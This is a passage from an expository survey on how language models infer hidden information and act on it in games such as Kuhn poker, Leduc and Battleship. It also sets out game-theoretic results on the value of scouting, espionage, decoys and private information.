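All three models did better than a player who gives every possibility equal probability, and worse than one who never updates. The second comparison is a little unfair, because the player who never updates is given the equilibrium posterior at the first decision of each hand, and so is correct by construction at that point. Most decisions in short games are first decisions. In Kuhn poker, fewer than one in ten of Qwen's decisions came later in the hand.

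The later decisions are a better test of updating, and the results there were different. Qwen's stated beliefs were somewhat closer to the truth than a belief that never changes, while OLMo's and Mistral's were about as far from the truth as that unchanging belief. So the models often got the starting belief wrong, when there was little or nothing to infer, and then learned little from what the opponent did.

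Some of the errors were in simple deductions. Leduc poker has two cards of each rank, so if the public card matches yours, the opponent can't hold that rank. The prompt included this rule and an instruction to give such a rank a probability of 0. Even so, between 5% and 10% of the beliefs in Leduc gave some probability to an impossible rank or none to a possible one, almost always in this situation. The prompt's formatting example, which showed three non-zero numbers, may have encouraged the mistake.

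### Moves that don't follow from the belief

The last two rows of the table compare each model's moves with its own stated beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are correct. A consistent player would put all its probability on best responses to its beliefs and score 1. The models scored between 0.39 and 0.53, while random choice scores between 0.36 and 0.38.

The chance level of agreement varies widely between games. A random action is a best response half the time in Kuhn poker but only 12% of the time in Liar's Dice, which has many more legal bids. Qwen's 44% agreement in Liar's Dice is therefore much further above chance than its 63% in Kuhn poker. OLMo's moves in Goofspiel never agreed with its stated belief, although random play would have agreed 36% of the time.

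In Kingston and colleagues' study, the models' moves show little sign of following a more accurate belief than the one they state. The models may still have such a belief, since Sobotka and colleagues' probes often found more accurate information inside a model than in its answers. Kingston and colleagues tested whether the moves follow one by comparing them with the best response to the equilibrium posterior instead of the stated belief. For Qwen, the margin over chance was 0.19, against 0.18 for the stated belief, and the other two models' margins also hardly changed.

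Sometimes a model's moves don't depend on the hidden information or even on its own card. Kingston and colleagues call a decision state-blind if the model makes the same move in every situation that offers the same legal actions, such as betting in Kuhn poker whether it holds the Jack, the Queen or the King. OLMo's play in Kuhn poker was entirely state-blind against all four opponents, and so was Mistral's in Leduc.

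Three models, five games and four opponents made 60 combinations. In 14, the model never saw two different prompts with the same available actions, so there was nothing to compare. In another eight, the equilibrium's most likely action didn't vary either, so a constant move was not a mistake. In the remaining 38, the model's moves were always state-blind in 10, never in 8 and sometimes in 20.

When a model ignores the situation, any agreement between its moves and its beliefs is a coincidence. Kingston and colleagues therefore recomputed the agreement using only combinations in which fewer than half the decisions were state-blind. Agreement was then 0.19 above chance for Qwen, 0.17 above for Mistral and 0.04 below for OLMo, though the Mistral and OLMo figures rest on only four combinations each. Qwen and Mistral seem to act on their stated beliefs to some extent, but far less than a consistent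 player would.

### How much depends on the prompt and the settings

State-blindness depended on the temperature and the prompt. When Kingston and colleagues raised the temperature to 0.2, which adds a little randomness to the output, the number of completely state-blind combinations fell from 16 of 46 to 5 of 50. (These counts include combinations where the equilibrium's action is also constant.) OLMo's share in Kuhn poker fell from 1.00 to 0.00, but it may still have been ignoring its card, because random variation also stops a model from making the same move every time. At temperature 0, an earlier version of the prompt produced nearly the reverse result in Kuhn poker, where Mistral ignored its card and OLMo mostly did not. The measure describes a model with a particular prompt and setting, so ranking the models by it would be a mistake.

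The belief results changed less at the higher temperature, with average distances ranging from 0.252 to 0.298, almost the same as before. Adding a record of recent hands to the prompt made the stated beliefs slightly worse for all three models, although it made their moves more varied in most games.

The most serious doubt is about the difference between the two prompts. The model is told to assume an opponent who can't be exploited when it is asked for a belief, but it is given no description of the opponent when it is asked for a move. A model that expects its actual opponent to bluff constantly could sensibly call a bet when holding the Queen, yet report that the King is three times as likely as the Jack when told to assume an equilibrium opponent. Kingston and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their data whether a model is failing to act on its belief or responding to the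 difference in prompts. They plan to repeat the experiment with matching prompts.

A model can also differ from the equilibrium without losing much. In Kuhn poker, 80% of the models' moves came within 0.01 of the value of the best available move against equilibrium play, and in Leduc 87% did. In Goofspiel and Liar's Dice, only a little over half were that close, so errors lost more value in those games.

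### Models that reason before they move

None of the models in the main experiments wrote out its reasoning before choosing. In an appendix, Sobotka and colleagues test three newer models through their public interfaces: GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning. The companies don't give access to hidden states, so these tests cover only stated beliefs.

The two reasoning models stated more accurate beliefs in almost every test. They identified the opponent's type better when it had separate habits in red and blue rounds than when it had one habit. The older models showed the opposite pattern. Separate habits provide more evidence, and a model that can write out its intermediate steps can use it. The reasoning models also mostly lacked the preference for particular letters. Their updates still drifted away from Bayes' rule over a long game, but more slowly.

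GPT-5.4 mini's payoffs suggest that the gap between its beliefs and actions depends partly on how hard the choice is. In matrix games, the best response to its stated belief would have earned more than its own play in 8.5% of games with two actions and 28.1% of games with three.

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) studies games in which players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. It measures a model's belief about the opponent's type, and its probability of choosing the optimal action, before and after it reasons about a move. Reasoning improved both measures against an opponent who always cooperates, one who plays at random, and one who cooperates until the first defection and then never again. It didn't help against tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. The paper concludes that reasoning helps a model turn its belief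 into an action whether or not the belief is correct, so a model that misidentifies its opponent may make the wrong move more reliably. Against the opponent who always cooperates, the average probability the model gave to the correct type also rose with experience, from 0.65 in the first ten rounds to 0.98 in the next ten.

*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) uses opponents that learn, rather than ones that follow simple rules. The game is hide-and-seek with two hiding places, and the seeker wins by choosing the same place as the hider. The simplest learning opponent estimates how often the model picks each place, and more advanced ones treat the model as a learner too. Because these opponents are programs, the researchers can look up exactly what each one predicts the model will do next.

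GPT-5.4, with a medium amount of reasoning, was poor at inferring the opponent's belief from the history of play. Its estimates had a typical error of about 16 percentage points, while always answering 50% would have given an error of about 11. Arithmetic doesn't explain this, because GPT-5.4 calculated the opponent's next move probabilities almost perfectly at 52 of 54 test points when Xie and colleagues supplied the opponent's exact rules. It could also usually act well on a correct belief. On another set of 54 decisions, it chose the best action 52 times when the researchers gave it the opponent's correct belief, compared with 36 times when it relied on its own estimate.

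This seems to conflict with Sobotka and colleagues, who found that the older models inferred more than they used. The difference in opponents explains some of the conflict. A player can estimate a fixed probability of playing A by counting, but a learning opponent's expectation changes every round and depends on rules the player has to guess. Choosing an action was also easy in hide-and-seek, because a seeker only needs to know which of two places is more likely. In such simple choices, recent models seem to mostly act on what they infer, and the inference is now the harder part. GPT-5.4 mini's results with three actions suggest that this may not hold in larger games.

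Hide-and-seek also shows that a model can play better without accurately estimating what its opponent believes. Training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on examples of good moves raised its result as seeker from −13.5 to +2.3 points per 50-round match against one of the advanced opponents. A version trained on a longer answer format also played better, but on six test histories its estimates of the opponent's belief were still less accurate than always answering 50%. This can happen because any forecast on the right side of 50% leads to the same move. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Observer, Not Player*, avoid the problem by having a model watch a match of rock-paper-scissors and forecast how often each result occurs. They score the probabilities and the implied average payoff separately. If every round is a draw, for instance, a forecast of half wins and half losses gives the correct average payoff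 even though it assigns no chance to a draw.

Even when a model's move agrees with its belief, the belief may be badly wrong. *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) tests this in a chess variant where each player can secretly transfer royal status from one piece to another, and capturing the royal piece wins the game. Each turn, the model gives its move and its probabilities for the location of the opponent's royal piece in a single reply, which avoids using two differently worded prompts. Over 80 games, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, captured 62 pieces that it rated at least 50% likely to be royal. If its probabilities had been accurate, at least 31 of these pieces would have been royal on average, but only one was.

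This is difficult partly because a piece left open to capture is less likely to be the royal one, which a good player would take into account. Joshi found a weaker form of the same overconfidence in four other setups, using GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each setup had only 8 to 24 such captures, too few for the differences between setups to mean much.

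## When is it worth paying to look?

In most of the games so far, a player learns about the opponent only from how the opponent plays. Other games also let a player scout, which means giving up a move, a unit or money to reveal part of what the opponent hides. To decide whether to scout, a player has to weigh that loss against how much the information would improve the next choice.

Suppose you and an opponent each submit a sealed, whole-number bid for a prize worth 10. The higher bidder takes the prize and pays that bid. You believe the opponent has bid either 2 or 6, with equal chance, so only bids of 3 and 7 make sense. A bid of 3 earns 7 if the opponent has bid 2 and nothing otherwise, for an average of 3.5. A bid of 7 always wins and earns 3. Without more information, 3 is the better bid.

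A scout who shows you the opponent's bid lets you bid 3 against the 2 and 7 against the 6. You then earn 7 half the time and 3 the other half, an average of 5. The scout is worth 5 − 3.5 = 1.5, so you gain by hiring one for less than that.

The value of information is this rise in expected payoff from seeing a piece of information before choosing, before its cost is deducted:

VOI = Σ P(report) × [best expected payoff given that report] − [best expected payoff with no report]

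In the first part, the player picks the best action for each possible report. In the second, the player must pick one action for all of them. If nobody else reacts, the difference can't be negative, because the player can always ignore a report and do what they would have done anyway.

### Scouts who are sometimes wrong

Suppose the scout is right only 80% of the time, whichever bid the opponent has made. After a report of a low bid, there is an 80% chance that the opponent bid low, so bidding 3 earns 5.6 on average, which is better than the sure 3 from bidding 7. After a report of a high bid, bidding 3 earns only 1.4 on average, so bidding 7 for a sure 3 is better. The two reports are equally likely, so the overall average is 4.3. This scout is worth 0.8, a little over half as much as a perfect one.

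A scout who is right with probability a is worth 3.5a − 2 if a is above 4/7, or about 57%. Below that, a report of a high bid still makes a high bid more likely, but not by enough to justify bidding 7. You would bid 3 after either report, so the scout would be worth nothing.

A second scout adds little here. If you hire two scouts who are each right 80% of the time and make their errors independently, you earn 4.38 on average, only 0.08 more than with one. When both report a low bid, you do what you would have done after one such report. When they disagree, their reports cancel out and you know no more than you did before hiring them.

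Information is also worth less to a player who already has a good idea of the answer. If the low bid has probability 0.9, bidding 3 earns 6.3 without scouting. A perfect scout raises this to 6.6, so it is worth only 0.3.

### More bits, less value

Another way to measure a report is by how much uncertainty it removes. Uncertainty, or entropy, is measured in bits:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

A choice between two equally likely possibilities has one bit of uncertainty, or entropy, and a choice among sixteen has four. Expected information gain is the entropy before the report minus the average entropy after it. This calculation doesn't include payoffs, so it can rank reports very differently from the value of information.

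| What you learn | Probability of the low bid | Expected information gain (bits) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bid, from a perfect scout | 1/2 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| The bid, from a scout right 80% of the time | 1/2 | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| The bid, from two such scouts | 1/2 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| The bid, from a perfect scout | 3/7 | 0.99 | 1.71 |
| The bid, from a perfect scout | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| The bid, from a scout right 80% of the time | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0 |
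| Which of 16 equally likely sums the opponent will have left | 1/2 | 4.00 | 0 |

The last row assumes that this is the final auction and that the leftover money has no connection with the bid. Under those assumptions, the report can't change what you do, even though it removes four bits of uncertainty. As Hirshleifer (1971) wrote in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, "Information is of value only if it can affect action." It helps most when the choice is close and a mistake would be expensive. In the fourth row, a perfect scout is therefore worth most when the low bid has probability 3/7, where bids of 3 and 7 earn the same, and not at one half, where you are most uncertain.

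The two measures also give different rankings in Kuhn poker. Suppose you hold the Queen, you have checked, and the opponent bets. If this opponent bets every hand, seeing their card gives you one bit of information and raises your average result from zero to half a chip. If they bet every King but only a third of their Jacks, seeing the card gives you less information, 0.81 bits, but raises your average result by more, 0.75 chips. If you hold the King instead, you should call whatever they have, so seeing their card is worth nothing. A player who always asks the question that gives the most bits would therefore sometimes pay for the wrong one, which matters when judging how language models choose questions.

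*An Empirical Framework for Discrete Games with Costly Information Acquisition* (2025) notes that when information is costly, players avoid collecting anything useless or redundant, so the best plan after buying a report is to follow it. An evaluator can therefore easily check whether an agent wasted its money by testing whether it would have made the same move whatever the report contained. Young and Belmonte (2020), in *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information*, cite an experiment by Eliaz and Schotter in which people also paid for information they didn't use, learning the strategy they were facing even though it had no effect on their choice.

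### When the opponent knows about the scout

Scouting can change what the opponent does, whereas checking a weather forecast doesn't change the weather. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* treats this as one of the main differences between competition and ordinary decisions.

In the auction, suppose the opponent had 6 to spend all along and bid 2 half the time to save money. A bid of 6 used to mean paying 6 whenever you bid 3. Once the opponent knows that you will see the bid and top it, a bid of 6 costs them nothing and makes you pay 7 instead of 3. They can therefore bid 6 every time. You now earn 3, which is half a point less than you earned with no scout at all. (An opponent who bids 2 because they have only 2 can't do this, so visible scouting is safer against a poor opponent than against a thrifty one.)

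In a standard example from economics, two firms produce the same good at no cost, and its price is 12 minus the total quantity they produce. If they choose quantities at the same time, each produces 4 and earns 16. If the second firm sees the first one's quantity before choosing, the first can produce 6, and the second's best response is to produce 3. The first firm then earns 18 and the second earns 9. As *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) explains, the second firm earns less because the first knows its quantity will be seen and chooses it accordingly.

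*Games with espionage* (Solan and Yariv, 2004) studies games in which one player can buy noisy information about the other's plans. *Strategically Acting on Information* (Wang, 2024) describes two opposing effects in this model. The spy benefits from knowing the plan, but the target knows about the spying and can gain a first-mover advantage by committing to a plan in advance.

In one of their cases, a chain store wants to scare off a competitor by threatening a price war. A price war would hurt the chain too, so a competitor that can't see the chain's plans has little reason to believe the threat. A competitor that can spy will stay out if it finds a real plan to fight, which gives the chain a reason to make one. Solan and Yariv find that spying occurs in these games if and only if the chain's payoff from committing first differs from its payoff in the ordinary equilibrium. In an earlier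 version, Solan and Yariv (1998) found that when spying is cheap enough, some chains plan to fight and others plan to give way. The plans have to vary because a competitor wouldn't pay to spy if it already knew what every chain would do.

For games with two actions per player, they also found that the price determines whether the spy buys information but not how much. A spy who buys acts as if the report were certain, although it may be wrong. The owner of the 80% scout does the same in the auction, bidding 3 after one report and 7 after the other.

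More accurate information can be a disadvantage to the player who gathers it. *Industrial Espionage with a Noisy Intelligence* (Tauman and Barrachina, 2012) models a firm that spies on a monopolist before deciding whether to enter its market. If both firms know how accurate the spying is, the monopolist benefits from perfect accuracy and the entrant prefers a less accurate source. If only the entrant knows, these preferences are reversed.

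### Using a secret without giving it away

Scouting in secret avoids this problem until the player acts on what the scout found. Someone who bids exactly one more than the opponent round after round will soon make the opponent suspicious. Wang's example is the Allied code-breakers of the Second World War, who could read German messages but would have revealed this by responding to all of them.

In Wang's model, one player secretly knows the other's move each round and can either use that knowledge, which earns 1, or miss on purpose. The other player believes the first is guessing and uses Bayes' rule to estimate how often the guesses succeed. When the estimate exceeds a limit, the other player stops playing for good.

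Suppose the estimate starts at 1/4, weighted as if it came from one success and three failures, and the limit is 1/2. Two successes bring the estimate to exactly 1/2, and a third in a row ends the game. One deliberate miss makes room for one more safe success. At the limit, the player can therefore take 1 now and finish, or miss now and take 1 in each of the next two rounds. If a reward that arrives one round later is worth δ times as much now, waiting is better when δ + δ² > 1, which means δ is above about 0.62. A player that patient alternates misses and successes forever, while a less patient one takes the final reward at once. When the limit is lower than 1/2, a moderately patient player does best, from some starting estimates, to miss one or more times, collect two more rewards and then let the game end.

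The target in this model is rather naive, and Wang acknowledges that a real opponent would probably notice such a regular pattern of misses. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) let the target respond by sending false messages. When the spy holds back, the target becomes less suspicious and more likely to send truthful messages, but this also makes it more tempting for the spy to act boldly, which would reveal the spying.

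### Old reports, decoys and lost time

A report about something that can change becomes noisy with age, even if it was perfectly accurate when the scout made it. Suppose the opponent can revise the bid until the auction closes, and each turn there is a one in five chance that they choose again, picking either 2 or 6 at random. A report that is three turns old is right about 76% of the time and is worth 0.65, down from 1.5 when it was new. After nine turns it is right just under 57% of the time and is worth nothing. In games with moving pieces, the value of a look therefore depends on how fast the pieces move as well as how much the look reveals.

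Information also loses its value when everyone else gets it. Hirshleifer uses the word "foreknowledge" for facts that will eventually become public, such as tomorrow's weather, where the only advantage is knowing early.

An opponent can use a decoy to make the scout's report wrong. In the auction, they could disguise a high bid as a low one. You would then bid 3, miss the prize, and lose the 3 you would have earned by bidding 7. Disguising a low bid as a high one hurts you more, because you pay 7 for a prize you could have had for 3. If the opponent disguises half of the high bids, the scout's value falls from 1.5 to 0.75. If they disguise half of the low bids instead, it falls to 0.5, and at three quarters of the low bids it reaches zero. These figures assume that you know how often the opponent uses decoys. A player who trusts every report can do worse than one with no scout. If the opponent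 disguises every low bid, the trusting player always bids 7 and earns 3, compared with 3.5 without a scout.

Defending against spies has its own risks. *Induced Price Leadership and (Counter-)Spying Rivals' Play under Incomplete Information* analyses a firm that spies on a rival's price before setting its own. A rival with low costs may try to protect itself by setting its price late, but the delay affects what the spying firm believes about it, so it fails as a defence. The rival may also pass distorted information through the spy.

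Scouting can take time even when it is free. Suppose looking takes one turn, and with probability t the opponent closes the auction and takes the prize before you can bid. A perfect scout then brings you 5 × (1 − t), so you should look only if t is below 30%. For a scout who is right 80% of the time, the limit is about 19%. If you already think the low bid has probability 0.9, even a perfect scout is worth waiting for only if t is below 4.5%. *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion for two players who each decide whether to look or act. A player's best response is to act at once when fairly sure either way, and to gather information when unsure. The players may also randomise so that the opponent can't be sure of acting first.

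### Why private information is safe in a zero-sum game

In a two-player zero-sum game, extra information that only one player receives can't lower that player's equilibrium value before any price is subtracted, even if the opponent knows the player has it.

This is because the equilibrium value in these games is the highest average payoff a player can guarantee whatever strategy the opponent uses. A player who receives more information can ignore it and use any of their old strategies. Each still guarantees as much as before, because the opponent has learned nothing about the hidden state and has no new strategies. The equilibrium value therefore can't fall, though it may rise.

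*Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams* (2022) points out that being able to ignore information is enough of an argument for a lone decision maker but not for a game, where the opponent may play differently against someone who might be informed. The argument above still holds because it relies on a guarantee, which covers every way the opponent might respond. The paper proves the result in general with a more delicate geometric argument.

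The half point you lost in the auction doesn't contradict this. You earned 3.5 without a scout only because the opponent bid 2 half the time. If their sole aim had been to hold down your profit, they would have bid 6 from the start, and your equilibrium value would have been 3 with or without the scout. The result covers only the profit a player can guarantee, so a player can still lose extra profit that came from an opponent's poor play.

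Information can also be worth less than the simple formula suggests. Young and Belmonte work through a game in which one player secretly picks 1 or 2 and the other guesses the number. A correct guess wins that many points from the picker, and a wrong one wins nothing. In equilibrium, both players choose 1 two thirds of the time, and the guesser wins 2/3 of a point on average. If the picker kept playing this way, a guesser who saw every pick would average 4/3. But a picker who knows that the guesser will see the number picks 1 every time, so the guesser wins only 1. Seeing the number therefore gains the guesser 1/3 of a point, half of what it would gain if the picker didn't adapt.

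In their version, the guesser can pay an "oracle" to reveal the pick. The oracle either tells the truth or stays silent, and paying more makes an answer more likely. In this game's equilibrium, the guesser never buys more than a 50% chance of an answer. Once the guesser is buying that much, further price cuts make the picker choose the safer number more often. When one more percentage point of probability costs 0.002 points, the picker chooses 2 only 10% of the time. Cheaper scouting can therefore make an opponent more cautious even when the scout doesn't look more.

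The condition that only one player receives the information is essential. *What restrictions do Bayesian games impose on the value of information?* (Lehrer and Rosenberg, 2003) gives a small example. Each player chooses A or B. The first player wins a point from the second if both choose A. In one version, the first player also wins a point if both choose B, and in the other, matching on B wins nothing. The two versions are equally likely.

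| Who knows which version it is | First player's value |
|---|---|
| Neither player | 1/3 |
| Only the first player | 1/2 |
| Both players | 1/4 |

If only the first player knows the version, they can choose B when matching on B wins and A when it doesn't. The opponent can't tell which to avoid, so the first player wins half the time. If both players know the version, the opponent chooses B when matching on B wins nothing. Learning the version therefore raises the first player's value if only they learn it, and lowers it if both players do.

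Whoever controls such a fact has some power over the game. In *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990) study a "maven", an outsider who knows something the players would like to know. They define the set of outcomes the maven can bring about by choosing what to tell the players, and derive the value of the maven's information from that set. In Lehrer and Rosenberg's example, a maven could charge the first player up to 1/6 of a point for a private tip, then charge the second player up to 1/4 of a point for the same tip.

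For finite zero-sum games, Pęski found an exact condition for one arrangement of information to be at least as good for a player as another in every game. Roughly, it must be possible to make the two arrangements identical by adding noise to the player's own information in the better one and to the opponent's information in the worse one. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2020) extends this result to a broad class of games with infinitely many possible signals and actions. A scout who is right 80% of the time is equivalent to a perfect scout with noise added, so a player in a zero-sum game never has reason to prefer the less accurate scout, unlike Tauman and Barrachina's entrant. *The Value of Information in Zero-Sum Games* (Gossner and Mertens, 2020) shows that two arrangements give the same value in every zero-sum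 game only if they are equivalent as information, as when a player receives the same report once in one arrangement and twice in the other.

### When knowing more makes a player worse off

Trade is not zero-sum, because both sides can gain from a sale. In trade, private information can hurt the person who has it. Suppose a used car is equally likely to be bad or good. A bad car is worth 4 to the seller and 6 to the buyer, and a good car is worth 10 to the seller and 12 to the buyer. The seller names a price, and the buyer accepts or refuses it.

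If neither the seller nor the buyer knows the car's condition, the car is worth 7 on average to the seller and 9 to the buyer. The seller asks 9, the buyer accepts, and the seller gains 2 on average.

Now suppose the seller has had the car inspected, and the buyer knows this but not the result. A price of 9 no longer works, because an owner of a good car wouldn't accept it and the buyer would conclude that any car offered at 9 was bad. The seller can still get 6 for a bad car, a gain of 2. The seller can ask 12 for a good car, but an owner of a bad car could also ask 12, and would gain 8 if the buyer agreed. Asking 12 for a bad car is no better than asking 6 only if the buyer accepts 12 at most a quarter of the time. The owner of a good car, who gains 2 from a sale at 12, then gains at most 0.5 on average. Averaged over both kinds of car, the seller gains at most (2 + 0.5) / 2 = 1.25.

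Even a free inspection leaves the seller at least 0.75 worse off. This money is lost rather than passed to the buyer, because at least three in four good cars go unsold even though the buyer values them more than the seller does. The seller would do better not to inspect the car if they could prove that they hadn't.

The result changes if the inspection is secret. A buyer who thinks the seller is ignorant will still pay 9. The seller can then sell a bad car for a gain of 5 and keep a good one, which gives an average gain of 2.5. So the same knowledge is worth 0.5 when the buyer doesn't suspect it and −0.75 or less when the buyer knows about it. Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, argues that the usual examples of harmful information compare two different games. Within one larger game where only one player's information improves, that player can't be worse off in equilibrium.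 On this view, the seller loses when the inspection is known because the buyer has also learned that the seller knows the car's quality.

Public information can make everyone worse off. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel repeat an example by Bassan and others in which two players guess the colour of a card in turn. If they make the same guess, each gets $2. If they differ, the one who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither knows the colour, the second player always chooses the opposite of the first, and each earns $3 on average. When both know it, both name the right colour and each gets $2.

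Hirshleifer found a similar conflict between private and public value in markets. In his example, everyone owns 100 units of corn now and the right to 200 more if the future turns out well or 80 if it turns out badly. If only one person learns which it will be, they can sell the claims that are about to become worthless, and their expected utility rises from 9.54 to 10.21, or to 10.88 if they speculate before the news becomes public. If everyone learns the news together, prices adjust at once, nobody can gain by trading, and expected utility stays at 9.54. Public news has value when people can still change what they produce. When they can't, and they start with different holdings, Hirshleifer shows that cautious traders would even pay to prevent an announcement before the market opens, because it would leave some of them holding worthless claims before they could share the risk.

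## Do language models seek the information that would help them most?

In the simplest test of scouting, the hidden information is fixed and no one tries to protect it. The player only has to work out which answers would improve its next choice and when to stop asking. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) built such a test from the board game Battleship in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*.

In their version, two players cooperate. The Spotter sees an 8×8 board with four ships, each two to five squares long. The Captain starts with a blank board and on each turn either fires at a square or asks the Spotter a yes-or-no question. The Captain has 40 shots and 15 questions, and the team wins by sinking every ship. Asking a question doesn't use up a shot.

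The researchers first had 42 people play in pairs. Each pair played six games and swapped roles between games. Each hit added 20 cents to their bonus, and each miss took away 10 cents. Pairs that asked more questions tended to aim better. Human Spotters correctly answered 92.5% of the 931 questions the researchers kept.

When language models answered the same questions, their accuracy ranged from 52.5% for GPT-4o mini, close to guessing, to 92.8% for o3. Accuracy rose by an average of 14.7 percentage points when the models reasoned first and then wrote a short program to compute the answer. They had the most trouble with questions that depended on earlier turns, such as "Is it longer than 3 tiles?" GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 72.8% to 60.4% on these questions, while people did about as well as on other questions. GPT-5 played the Spotter in all the experiments with model Captains, so that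 differences between Spotters could not affect the results.

### How a program can choose the question

Grand and colleagues tested Llama-4-Scout (a small model), GPT-4o and GPT-5 as Captains, first alone and then with a program that handles the probabilities. About a billion boards are possible, so the program works with a sample:

1. It draws random boards that match every square revealed so far.
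2. After each answer, it multiplies the weight of every board that agrees with the answer by 0.9 and the weight of every other board by 0.1. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1. This allows for a Spotter who is wrong one time in ten.
3. The language model proposes several questions. A model translates each into code, which the program runs on every sampled board to find p, the probability that the true answer is yes.
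4. The program picks the question with the highest expected information gain.
5. It finds the best shot by adding up, for each square, the weights of the boards that have a ship there.
6. It calculates how likely the best shot would be to hit after each possible answer, averages the results and multiplies by 0.95. If this is higher than the best shot's chance of hitting now, the Captain asks. Otherwise, the Captain fires.

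With a Spotter who is wrong one time in ten, the information gain in step 4 is

EIG = H(0.1 + 0.8p) − H(0.1)

where H(x) is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer that has probability x of being yes. A question that splits the boards evenly gives 0.53 bits, the maximum. If p is 1/4, it gives 0.41 bits, and if the Captain could already work out the answer, it gives none. Llama once asked whether there was a ship in row A when the answer was already certain.

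As an example of step 6, suppose the best shot now has a 40% chance of hitting. The answer is equally likely to be yes or no, and the best shot would then have a 60% chance after a yes or a 30% chance after a no. The average is 45%, which becomes 42.75% when multiplied by 0.95. This is still above 40%, so the Captain should ask.

The program therefore chooses a question by how many bits of information it would provide, but decides whether to ask it based on the chance of a hit. As a result, it can skip a different question that would improve the next shot more.

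### Better questions and poor aim

The targeting score combines the share of shots that hit with the share of ship squares found. A Captain who finds every ship square but misses with half the shots scores 0.67. Each model Captain played 54 games.

| Captain | Targeting score | Questions per game | Bits per question | Questions that reveal nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.615 | 8.2 | 0.351 | 2.8% |
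| Program that never asks | 0.614 | 0 | – | – |
| Llama-4-Scout alone | 0.367 | 14.9 | 0.242 | 18.5% |
| Llama, program picks the question | 0.393 | 14.8 | 0.469 | 0.2% |
| Llama, program aims | 0.685 | 14.3 | 0.266 | 14.6% |
| Llama, program does both | 0.741 | 13.9 | 0.479 | 0.1% |
| Llama, program also decides when to ask | 0.764 | 15.0 | 0.490 | 0% |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.450 | 14.1 | 0.296 | 14.6% |
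| GPT-4o, program does all three | 0.782 | 15.0 | 0.513 | 0% |
| GPT-5 alone | 0.716 | 8.0 | 0.470 | 0.2% |
| GPT-5, program picks the question and aims | 0.722 | 7.2 | 0.499 | 0% |

Llama and GPT-4o wasted about one question in six, but their main weakness was aiming. A program that asks nothing and always fires at the most likely square scored 0.614, far more than either model scored with 14 or 15 answers. Having the program choose Llama's questions nearly doubled the information per question but raised the targeting score by only 0.026, while letting Llama ask its own questions and having the program aim raised it by 0.318. The program aimed better with the answers to Llama's questions than without them, so the questions provided useful information that Llama couldn't use. GPT-5 gained almost nothing from the program's help.

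Grand and colleagues also compared Captains by how many shots they needed on the same board. With the full method, Llama's win rate rose from 8% to 82% against humans and from 0% to 67% against GPT-5. Running Llama with this method for all 54 games cost $1.44, compared with $144 for GPT-5 alone. However, Llama only proposed the questions, and a program written for Battleship did most of the remaining work.

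GPT-5 also left about seven questions unused in each game, though it had no reason to save them because questions don't count against the Captain in this comparison. Llama with the full method used all 15, which probably explains part of its lead. Grand and colleagues, however, treat asking fewer questions as a sign of skill, because GPT-5 and the human players learned more from each question.

Grand and colleagues repeated the experiment with Guess Who, in which the player identifies a character by asking about traits. They used 100 characters and allowed eight questions and one guess. Seven perfect yes-or-no questions can separate 128 characters, so a perfect player would have one to spare. Every player asks all eight, so the result depends only on the questions and the final guess.

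| Share of 60 games won | Llama-4-Scout | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 30.0% | 61.7% |
| Program picks the question | 45.0% | 72.9% |
| Program makes the guess | 55.0% | 66.7% |
| Program does both | 72.4% | 90.0% |

Here too, both models did better when the program guessed for them, so they weren't making full use of the answers. Better questions seem to have helped GPT-4o more than better guesses did, but each figure has a standard error of about 6 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

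### Two points a look

In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), the player sees a table of prizes and baskets. The table shows how much each prize is worth but hides the cells that give the number of each prize in each basket, from 0 to 10. The player loses points, usually 2, for each cell they uncover. They then take one basket and earn the value of its contents.

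Suppose there are five baskets and the prizes are worth 1, 3, 8, 17 and 1 points. A cell in the 17-point row can change a basket's value by up to 170 points, while a cell in a 1-point row can change it by up to 10. A player who uncovers all 25 cells loses 50 points. A sensible player uncovers mainly cells in the 17-point row and soon stops.

Among the eight models, all from early 2025 or earlier, GPT-3.5 Turbo almost always chose a basket without looking. GPT-4o mini often uncovered many cells, typically in multiples of five, as if opening whole rows or columns. Choosing at random earns 150 points on average, and the best possible play earns 183.6. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 146.5 and GPT-4o mini 143.0, so opposite mistakes led to nearly the same score. People averaged 160.9. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with 163.0, which is less than 40% of the way from random to optimal play.

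*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) found that models explored too little in a simpler task, where they chose repeatedly between two options with unknown chances of a reward. They settled on one option too readily, and raising the temperature made their choices look more varied without changing the underlying strategy.

Counting a model's looks shows which mistake it makes but not why. GPT-4o mini may have overestimated what it would learn, ignored the price of looking, or failed to stop when it knew enough.

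### Giving the model the odds

Giving the model the probabilities is one way to separate these explanations. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) does this in a game with three boxes, one of which holds a prize worth 1. The player can check a box or guess. Each check multiplies the final reward by γ, so if γ is 0.8, a correct guess after two checks earns 0.64. The paper's rule is to guess the most likely box if its probability is above γ, and otherwise to check it.

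They tested Qwen3-8B, a small model, on 100 games.

| Prompt | Average reward | Games that followed the rule |
|---|---|---|
| No odds, no written reasoning | 0.441 | 11% |
| No odds, reasoning | 0.476 | 23% |
| Odds, no reasoning | 0.436 | 20% |
| Odds and reasoning | 0.625 | 94% |
| The rule itself | 0.649 | 100% |

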